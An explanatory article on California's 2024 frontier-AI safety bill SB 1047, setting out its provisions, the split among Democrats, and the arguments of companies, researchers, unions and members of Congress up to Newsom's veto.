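# How California's SB 1047 divided Democrats

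## The bill and four explanations of the split over it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models, to test them for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and to take precautions against it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February. Both houses of the Legislature, where Democrats hold large majorities, passed it at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29.

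By then some of the best-known Democrats in the state had come out against the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, called it "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed" in a radio interview, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who represent parts of Silicon Valley in Congress, also opposed it. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener's, wanted more work with industry and community groups before the state legislated. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models and who is on bad terms with Wiener, thought California should probably pass it. These positions do not easily fit the usual picture of Democrats regulating business while Republicans resist.

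Only Democrats had put their names to the bill. A release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, lists Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as his coauthors. In Sacramento a "sponsor" is an outside group that brings a bill to a legislator or campaigns for it, and SB 1047 had three. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which describes itself as nonpartisan, is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Encode Justice, now called Encode, organizes young people around AI policy. Economic Security California Action is a progressive advocacy group. The three sponsors gave somewhat different reasons for supporting the bill in their joint statement after the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund warned of catastrophic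 threats that might arrive quickly, while Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action wrote mostly about the power of technology companies. The coalition combined a fairly new worry about catastrophe with an older progressive complaint about corporate power.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a rough measure of the training run's size, and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The dollar floor would have kept the law from spreading to smaller developers as computing got cheaper. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations for $60 million would have been exempt. From 2027 a state agency, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, could have changed the computing threshold but not the dollar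 floor, which would have risen only with inflation. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described the models targeted by an earlier version as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

Companies often fine-tune somebody else's model, which means training it further on new data. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. The original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care over "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some copies with lighter fine-tuning. This mattered most to companies that publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training, because anyone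 can then download and alter them.

All the main duties concerned "critical harm". The definition included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be a crime if a person did them, and other comparably grave threats to public safety. It did not cover bias, lost jobs, ordinary deepfakes, or harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources.

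Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm from later modifications, and when it would shut a model down. It had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had complied. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol and publish it, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

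The legal standard for these duties was "reasonable care", a familiar idea from negligence law. Earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance". A court would have considered the quality of a company's protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how rigorously it investigated risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similar models. None of these factors was conclusive, so matching competitors would not have guaranteed that a company won in court, although doing less than they did would have exposed it to liability.

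The shutdown duty, which critics called a kill switch, would have covered only training runs and copies under the developer's own control, not copies that other people had downloaded. From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year, and a chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed a yearly statement of compliance. Companies would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the attorney general. The bill would also have barred companies from stopping or punishing employees who took evidence of violations or dangerous models to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. The same protection would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

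The attorney general could sue to enforce the bill. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for any later violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those limits come to about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. The final text still allowed penalties for an imminent threat and did not make court orders depend on harm, so KQED overstated the change when it reported that the bill no longer allowed suits over negligent practices before a catastrophe.

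The last main part of the bill, which had little to do with catastrophe, proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and start-ups that could not afford computing power on their own. It would be housed in the University of California if possible. The bill itself would only have set up a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster, provided the Legislature funded it.

### Why the fight took place among Democrats

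In October 2024 Democrats held 62 of the 79 occupied seats in the Assembly and 31 of the 40 in the Senate, CalMatters (2024) reported. An ordinary bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, according to the California Budget Center. Democrats could therefore lose 21 of their members in the Assembly and 10 in the Senate and pass a bill without Republican votes. Republicans alone could neither pass a bill nor block one, so a bill was in real danger only when other Democrats opposed it.

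Much of that danger comes before a floor vote. Local News Matters (2024) counted more than 2,300 bills that died without one in the two years to December 2024. Of these, 1,045 died on the "suspense file", where the appropriations committees send bills that the ruling party would rather avoid because of cost or politics. Committee chairs never gave another 668 a hearing. SB 1047 got through the committees, which suggests that Democratic leaders in the Legislature were at least willing to let it pass.

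A bill passes in California only if a majority of the membership of each house votes for it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no (Counsel Stack, *California Constitution*). In an April 2024 analysis of more than a million votes since 2017, CalMatters (2024) found that Democrats voted "no" less than 1 percent of the time and had no recorded vote 4.5 percent of the time. For Republicans, the figures were 21 percent and about 12 percent. Bill Essayli, a Republican in the Assembly, called not voting "a polite 'no'". Democrats who dissent openly can be punished. The party briefly took a committee assignment away from Jasmeet Bains after she cast its only no vote on a Newsom gas-price bill. A Democratic no vote on SB 1047 is therefore strong evidence of opposition, but a missing vote may reflect either opposition or an unrelated absence, and the record does not show which.

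A bill starts in its author's house. If the second house amends it, the first house holds a concurrence vote on whether to accept the changes. The Senate passed SB 1047 in May, the Assembly passed an amended version on August 28, and the Senate concurred the next day. The governor can then sign a bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it, as the California Budget Center explains. The article on vetoes in Justia's *California Constitution* sets a September 30 deadline for bills from the end of a two-year session. Newsom acted on SB 1047 one day before that deadline.

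Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of all members in each house, 54 in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. Democrats held enough seats, but SB 1047 had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, so an override would have needed six members who had not supported the bill the first time. The Legislature last overrode the veto of a bill in 1979, and of a budget item in February 1980, according to Micheli (2024), in *Data on California Veto Overrides*. Broad support for a bill makes an override little more likely. CalMatters found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both houses by more than two-thirds, including another Wiener bill, on drug costs, which passed the Assembly 70–0.

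Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, attributed the habit to party loyalty and to fear that the governor would veto a rebel's other bills. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, said legislators are happy to let the governor kill a bill so they don't have to vote against it. If Kousser is right, some Democrats with doubts about SB 1047 may have voted with its author and left Newsom to stop it, which would make the roll calls weaker evidence of support than they look.

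### Party, industry, jurisdiction and office

The party explanation, the simplest of the four, is that Democrats favor regulating AI and Republicans oppose it. If that is right, Democratic legislators should have voted yes and Republicans no, Democrats in Congress should have backed the bill or kept quiet, and a Democratic governor should have signed it. Later bills should do well wherever Democrats govern. Pelosi and Newsom are two large exceptions, but party might still explain how rank-and-file legislators in Sacramento voted. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* classes SB 1047 as a "Partisan Bill" because all four authors were Democrats, while Senator Scott Wiener's office called the final vote bipartisan. It would count against the party explanation if a significant number of Republicans voted yes, or if many Democrats voted no or did not vote.

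The party gap helps to settle this. It is the percentage of voting Democrats who voted yes minus the percentage of voting Republicans who did, in percentage points. Suppose a chamber has 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans. On one bill, 24 Democrats vote yes, 3 vote no and 3 do not vote, while 2 Republicans vote yes, 6 vote no and 2 do not vote. The bill has the support of 24 of the 27 voting Democrats (89 percent) and 2 of the 8 voting Republicans (25 percent), so the party gap is 64 points. A gap near zero would mean that party did not predict how members voted.

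The measure ignores members who don't vote, which is a problem in California, where custom suggests that Democrats who dislike a bill withhold their votes rather than vote no. Suppose half the Democrats in the invented chamber do this, so that 15 vote yes and none votes no. The Democratic share rises to 100 percent and the gap widens to 75 points, yet the bill fails with 17 of the 21 votes it needs. Counting all members reduces the gap to 30 points (50 percent minus 20), which better reflects the division among Democrats.

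For comparison, averages from CalMatters imply that about 99 percent of voting Democrats and about 76 percent of voting Republicans support a typical bill, a gap of about 23 percentage points. Those averages include many uncontested bills, so a disputed bill should show a wider gap anyway.

In the sponsors' joint statement, Olle instead attributed the bill's failure to "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". In this industry explanation, safety advocates (the people and groups seeking binding rules against catastrophic harm) opposed AI companies and their investors, and politicians of either party took sides according to their ties. If it is right, the legislators who voted no or did not vote should be those with technology companies in their districts or among their donors. Opponents in Congress should come mainly from the Silicon Valley area, the governor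 should change position when the companies do, and later bills should pass once the companies stop objecting.

The opponents named by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection were trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, which gives the industry explanation some initial support. But the explanation works only if industry held roughly one view. Anthropic, a leading developer, judged the bill good on balance, and several start-ups supported it. The more companies disagreed, the less a politician's ties to industry predict how that politician will view the bill, unless it is clear which companies those ties are to. Opponents with no industry ties would be a more serious problem for this explanation.

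The Chamber of Commerce argued instead that safe AI development was a matter "appropriately being addressed at the federal level" (CalChamber, April 2024). According to the jurisdiction explanation, this objection was sincere, and people divided over whether a state or Congress should make the rules. If so, state legislators of either party had little reason to object, members of Congress had plenty, and a governor who agreed with those members would veto the bill whatever its contents. The objectors would also oppose later state bills, however mild, but support similar rules in Congress.

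Wiener answered that Congress was paralyzed on technology and would not act. The bill also said it would not apply where federal law preempted, or displaced, it. This clause added little, since valid federal law prevails over state law anyway, but it makes the bill harder to read as a challenge to Congress. It would count against the jurisdiction explanation if an opponent disliked the bill's contents, proposed nothing in Congress, or later accepted a state law. Pelosi's comment to KQED radio that California had "the responsibility to do the right thing" is some evidence against it, because someone who thought the state should stay out would be unlikely to say that.

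According to the office explanation, politicians' positions depended less on arguments about the bill than on the offices they held. A state senator answers to one district, while a governor answers to the whole state and needs the taxes that technology companies and their employees pay. A member of Congress may have those companies as constituents and donors. If this explanation were right, legislators would be freer to vote for the bill than a governor would be to sign it, and members of Congress would divide by district. Later bills would gain or lose supporters as politicians began running for other offices.

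Motives are hard to prove. Politico reported the idea that Pelosi opposed the bill because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for her House seat, and Pelosi replied that her position had "nothing to do with elections". The office explanation is also easy to fit after the fact, because almost any stand will please some voter or donor. The best evidence against it would be politicians who change office and keep their position. Wiener may turn out to be one. CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reports that he won her seat in November 2026. He wants a strong federal regulator but still opposes broad preemption of state AI laws, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). It is too early to count him, because he has not yet served in Congress.

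More than one of these explanations can be true. The Chamber's argument about Congress came from an industry lobby, and it may have been sincere, convenient or both. Party might explain most of the floor votes, and something else the veto. A Silicon Valley Democrat who opposed SB 1047 fits the industry and office explanations equally well, so that case doesn't help us choose between them. More useful are cases where the explanations predict different positions: Republicans in Sacramento who voted yes, Democrats in Congress from districts with few technology companies, and politicians who changed jobs while the issue stayed the same. Later state bills mild enough for the companies to accept are another good test, because an objection to state regulation as such would still apply to them.

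## Companies, investors, researchers and unions on each side

Companies and campaign groups were on both sides of SB 1047, which complicates the industry explanation. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the bill as having prominent supporters and detractors in industry, government and civil society, and the positions that groups had registered with the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection by June 2024 look similarly mixed. Supporters included small AI companies such as Elicit, venture funds such as Lionheart Ventures, and SEIU California, the state council of a large service workers' union. Opponents included the technology trade associations, but also the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, neither of which has an obvious stake in frontier models. Some opponents may simply have disliked new liability, as business lobbies usually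 do.

Most of the best-known companies objected. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), although a Reuters story on ThePrint attributes a similar remark to Meta. Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, circulated a letter of opposition signed by more than 130 founders, according to The Markup, or more than 140 companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) launched a campaign website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives.

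### Liability, start-ups and the threat to leave

Y Combinator's most alarming claim was that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". It was based on a rule in that summer's drafts that required developers to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury. In an open letter on July 1, Wiener (2024) replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, and that a mistaken prediction about a model is not a lie. A month later, a16z (2024) argued more narrowly that company officers would have to swear to how much harm a model might do and how likely its safeguards were to fail, with no agreed way to measure either. It said their lawyers would therefore tell them to list every risk they could think of. That is a fair criticism of the certificate, but it doesn't support the claim that developers could be jailed for honest mistakes.

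The two sides also disagreed about how much civil liability the bill added. Wiener pointed out that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under tort law, the law on compensation for injuries. a16z answered that contracts between developers and users often limit such claims. But the case it cited concerns purely financial losses, and a bystander injured in a cyberattack has signed no such contract. a16z had a stronger argument about the penalties of 10 and 30 percent of computing costs and the power to have a model shut down or deleted, which do go beyond ordinary tort law.

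Wiener also overstated his case when he wrote that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. According to the committee's June summary, the bill allowed court action over an imminent risk, and Anthropic read the July text as allowing large penalties even if no harm had occurred. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech" and that the companies were afraid of meeting the standards that apply to almost every other product.

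Wiener responded to concerns about start-ups by saying that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. a16z replied that even young AI companies routinely spend that much, but its evidence was that several had raised more than $100 million, which is not the same as spending it on training one model. It also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, but it was counting all the computing used to make those models, while the bill applied that figure to the fine-tuning of a covered model. a16z also complained that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost. This complaint was better founded, and the final text added a minimum of $10 million.

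Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" in an interview published by a16z, meaning that large companies would bend the rules to their own advantage. The Chamber of Progress likewise told the Assembly committee that the bill would entrench the biggest developers. Google and Meta evidently did not expect to benefit, since their letters opposed the bill. The argument could still be right, because a rule can hurt large companies and hurt their smaller rivals more.

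Some opponents made the more basic objection that the bill regulated the wrong people. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, complained that it regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". a16z noted that federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks, and Midha wanted legislators to target malicious users instead.

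Anthropic (2024) gave perhaps the best reply to this in a July letter to the Assembly, though it did not then support the bill. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, a court will not blame the manufacturer, who could not realistically have prevented it. An AI model is different, Anthropic argued, because its developer can train it to refuse. The dispute then depends on how much misuse a developer can prevent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can prevent a good deal, much more than one that publishes the weights for anyone to alter.

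Opponents also predicted that companies would leave California. Y Combinator said that companies based elsewhere would escape the bill, and Wiener replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. a16z found nothing in the text that tied the bill to doing business in California. Because courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, it concluded that a developer could avoid the bill by moving. It also thought the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce.

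a16z argued that companies do react to regulation, citing new headquarters and facilities that Apple, HP and Tesla had opened in other states, and decisions by Apple and Meta to withhold AI models from the European Union. Wiener's counterexample was California's 2018 privacy law, which people in the industry had wrongly predicted would drive everyone out. The European case is the closest to what opponents feared, but withholding a product from a market is cheaper than moving the engineers who build it, and doing so in California would have meant giving up the state's customers.

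### Open models and the split among researchers

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, which users had downloaded more than 300 million times by August 2024. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would discourage such releases.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, made the same argument on behalf of universities and small companies. CalChamber quoted her August commentary in Fortune at length. She called the bill "well-meaning" but argued that no developer can predict every use of a model, so penalties for misuse would make developers pull back. She also argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might later delete. Universities have little computing power and need open models for teaching and research, so she thought fewer releases of these models would be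 a "death knell" for academic AI.

Li's point about deletion was largely out of date. The committee's June amendments had limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, as Wiener had stressed in July. Her point about releases was much stronger, and the Assembly committee, which backed the bill, had conceded part of it. Under the June text, a developer would have remained responsible for its model after someone else fine-tuned it with almost 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. The committee's staff wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible."

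The staff illustrated the problem with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI also said that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one token for every 65 million in the original training, so very little extra training might undo a developer's safeguards. The later change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" helped because developers would no longer have had to give assurances about every altered copy. Courts would still have had to decide what reasonable care means for a model that nobody can take back.

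Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and co-founder of the open-licensing group Creative Commons, argued instead that the bill would make open models safer and therefore more popular with developers, who would face less risk of harm and of liability for it. His argument is plausible for a start-up choosing a model to build on, but less reassuring to a company deciding whether to publish one.

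Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Three of the six best open models were already Chinese, according to a ranking method he had helped devise, so they had become competitive for reasons other than the bill.

Several groups that cared about open models still wanted safety rules. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener on August 8 with EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. They supported the bill's goals but wanted changes so that it would not harm open-source developers (Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, 2024). The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, two digital rights groups, had registered as "support if amended" in June. All five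 organizations criticized the text, but their positions differed from those of the trade associations.

Among the most famous researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, while Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Researchers and students from seven University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill, as did students and postdoctoral researchers from Stanford and the University of Southern California. They called its benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". Ng, a Stanford professor, said in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that legislators should regulate "concrete risks of actual applications" instead.

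They disagreed mostly about whether anyone could know enough about these dangers to legislate before an accident. The statement's signatories doubted that forecasts of AI risk and tests of dangerous capabilities were scientific. Anthropic, which ran such tests with outside biodefense and cybersecurity experts, thought serious misuse might become possible within one to three years. Opponents were right that no AI model had yet caused a mass-casualty event, but that was weak evidence about the models the bill covered, which would be more powerful than any then in existence.

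### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

In July, Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes. The company wanted to replace most enforcement before any harm occurred with deterrence. A developer would write and publish its own safety protocol and be truthful about it, and the state would not dictate the contents. If weaknesses in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

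The argument for this was that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. Anthropic's own protocol was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the protocol to a product launch. A state agency with no experience building frontier models might require precautions that did not work.

Wiener amended the bill on August 15. Anthropic got some of its main requests and few of its smaller ones:

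| Anthropic's request | Did the bill change? |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state regulator | Yes, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Yes |
| Make the quality of a company's protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or false protocols and imminent threats | Partly. Penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but court orders did not |
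| Treat fine-tuning as creating a new model only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever was higher | Partly. The bill adopted the $10 million minimum |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No. The limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud computing customers | No |
| Narrow whistleblower protections and exclude contractors | No |

On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was halfway between the original and the company's own proposal (Anthropic, 2024). The bill therefore did not meet Anthropic's condition for supporting it, but Amodei wrote that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". He said Anthropic was not certain of this, and he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

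Amodei's main reason was that the bill would make every large developer adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it. Some had none, others were vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests. Tying liability to the quality of the protocol would also give companies a reason to write good ones and to pay for research into reducing risks. Amodei expected the cost to be manageable for a company like his, but he worried that auditors would have to judge compliance with vague phrases such as "reasonable care", and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred. Anthropic criticized SB 1047 more harshly in 2025, when it endorsed SB 53 and wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier bill.

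Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had similar protocols, but Google and OpenAI objected to the bill. This makes it harder to explain Anthropic's position as an attempt to impose on competitors a burden it had already taken on. The companies seem to have differed in how urgent they thought binding rules were and how far they trusted California to write them.

Wiener told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom at a time of large budget deficits, and that he would not have accepted any that made it weak. The changes won little support from the industry. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added "flexibility and clarity" but still saw substantial problems.

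OpenAI came out against the bill on the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that rules on frontier models belonged with the federal government because they concerned national security and competition with China. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that federal agencies had the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that states would compete with them for scarce staff. He was content for states to regulate issues like deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was almost right, as Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols but proposed no changes to the text.

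Taken at face value, OpenAI's letter is good evidence for the jurisdiction explanation, but none of the federal measures it described would have required OpenAI to test a model. Kwon listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, and described them as backing a federal AI safety institute, giving researchers computing resources and improving AI education. Anthropic agreed that Congress might in theory be the best place for these rules, but doubted that it would act in time. Microsoft also preferred federal legislation and told KQED that it had taken no position on SB 1047. All three companies saw advantages in federal rules, but OpenAI opposed the state bill while Anthropic cautiously favored it.

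### Employees, unions and Elon Musk

Musk supported the bill even though it would probably have covered xAI. This was consistent with his earlier statements, as he had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

On September 9, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter to Newsom supporting SB 1047. Many disagreed with their current or former employers about the bill. The letter is evidence of dissent inside the industry, but it doesn't show what most employees thought, because the signers were a small fraction of the companies' staff and some had already left.

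Some of them had a direct interest in the bill's whistleblower protections. Existing law mainly protected employees who reported violations of the law, so it helped little when no law covered the danger. In June more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had asked for better protection, and the Assembly committee soon recommended it. One of the former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that year. He told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval, and that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led somebody to report it promptly. Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about these provisions in their letters. Anthropic, the large developer friendliest to the bill, wanted them narrower because it feared leaks of trade secrets.

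SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television performers, and the National Organization for Women also wrote to Newsom in support. More than 120 Hollywood figures, including Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill, signed a separate statement. The bill did not cover lost work or ordinary deepfakes, so although actors had obvious reasons to fear AI, their support looks more like a general wish to make technology companies answerable than self-protection. Because labor unions and women's groups are important allies of Democratic politicians, their backing makes it harder to blame prominent Democrats' opposition on pressure from the party's usual supporters.

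### Financial ties and the joint veto letter

Each side accused the other of serving its funders. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things". EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to the movement, funded the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored the bill. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded some of the other groups on Tan's list. The sponsors also had a link to a frontier developer, because Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, advised xAI.

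The opponents' ties were mostly commercial. a16z acknowledged in its letter to Wiener that its funds had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. Ng ran an AI investment fund, Stoica had co-founded Databricks, and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. They stood to lose money if the bill made AI development more expensive, while the nonprofits depended on donors who already worried about catastrophe. These ties predict people's positions only loosely. Li and Hinton, for example, had both worked for Google but took opposite sides.

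a16z's campaign against the bill was the most public and confrontational, but Astral Codex Ten, a blog that published the supporters' account of the fight, judged that the firm was only one of several major opponents and perhaps not the most politically influential.

On August 27, the day before the Assembly vote, eight organizations wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) gives the letter's full text and signatories. They included the Chamber of Progress, which calls itself center-left, and two free-market think tanks, R Street and TechFreedom. The others were the Bay Area Council, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. They described themselves as coming "from across the ideological spectrum", which was true in terms of party politics. Chamber of Progress' *Tech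 Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) calls it a "tech industry letter" and says that the group's corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions.

The eight groups acknowledged that the bill's supporters had made several amendments in good faith. Their main objection remained that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, which only a completely new bill could have resolved. They called the harms "entirely theoretical" and warned against copying Europe, where they thought regulation had stifled the technology sector. They also said that the average market price of cloud computing, which the $100 million threshold relied on, would be almost impossible to determine because large customers negotiate their own terms. This was a real difficulty, though the Assembly committee's version had let developers make their own reasonable assessment of the cost.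 The groups also complained that the bill now did too little, because the amendments had reduced the CalCompute cluster to "a mere feasibility study".

The opponents also borrowed arguments from Democrats in Congress. The joint letter quoted eight members of California's delegation, OpenAI cited Pelosi and Lofgren, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna in its own letter to Newsom. Newsom, a Democrat, could not ignore members of his own party as easily as he could ignore R Street.

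## The case against the bill from Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress

Nine California Democrats in the US House of Representatives publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, represented San Jose and was the ranking Democrat on the House Science Committee, which handles AI legislation. In a letter to Scott Wiener on August 7, she acknowledged that members of Congress seldom comment on state bills. She wrote that she had not expected the bill to move quickly and now felt obliged to give her views. She asked the Legislature to "put this bill aside for further study and consideration" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

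Four days later, Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. He found her remark about speed "somewhat puzzling", since he had published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and the bill had since passed five committees and the Senate.

On August 15, before the Assembly had voted on the bill, Lofgren and seven colleagues asked Newsom to veto it. The other signers were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported that an Assembly committee approved the bill that same day and that Wiener agreed to many of the changes Anthropic had requested, so parts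 of the letter were out of date almost at once.

Nancy Pelosi issued her own statement on August 16, calling the bill "more harmful than helpful", according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*. She made few arguments herself and mostly referred readers to Lofgren, the eight members' letter and Fei-Fei Li's commentary. Her statement mattered because she was a former Speaker and still one of the most powerful Democrats in the country.

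Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again on August 19, this time to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly. They had now seen the amendments, so their letter is the best guide to the remaining objections. They told Rivas that Wiener had made "great improvements", and they particularly liked the new public reporting requirements, according to the text published by the House Science Committee Democrats. They also supported the CalCompute cluster and the whistleblower protections, as Lofgren had on August 7, but they still thought the Legislature should reject the bill.

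San Francisco Mayor London Breed came out against the bill on August 26, two days before the Assembly vote. She agreed with its general aim but wanted to avoid "unnecessary bureaucracy". The San Francisco Chronicle could not reach her office to clarify what she meant by this, according to *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters*, the version of its story in Government Technology. Wiener had already dropped the proposed state regulator, though the bill still created a board to oversee the rules. He replied that he fully supported Breed and would keep working with her on housing and transportation.

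Most of California's 40 House Democrats at the time joined neither the letters nor Pelosi's statement. Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House task force on AI, did not sign the letters. Pelosi had cited that task force's work as evidence that Congress was dealing with the subject.

### Immature tests and unproven dangers

Lofgren mainly argued that SB 1047 made a company's legal duties depend on tests that were not ready. Researchers had no standard way to find out whether a model could help someone cause mass casualties. Without one, a developer could not know when it had tested enough, and a court would struggle to decide whether the developer had been careful.

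She and Eshoo told Rivas that researchers disagreed even about the scope and definitions of AI safety. As an example, they cited a 2023 paper in which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sudden new abilities other researchers had reported in large models resulted from how those researchers had scored the tests. This was an odd choice, because if a model's abilities grow smoothly as it gets larger, developers can predict them more easily, which makes testing more useful.

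Wiener answered that the largest developers had already promised to run safety tests, first to the White House and then at an international summit in Seoul. He also warned that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. The promises suggest that the companies thought testing was possible and worth doing, but not that the tests were good enough to decide whether a company should pay a penalty of 10 percent of a model's computing costs.

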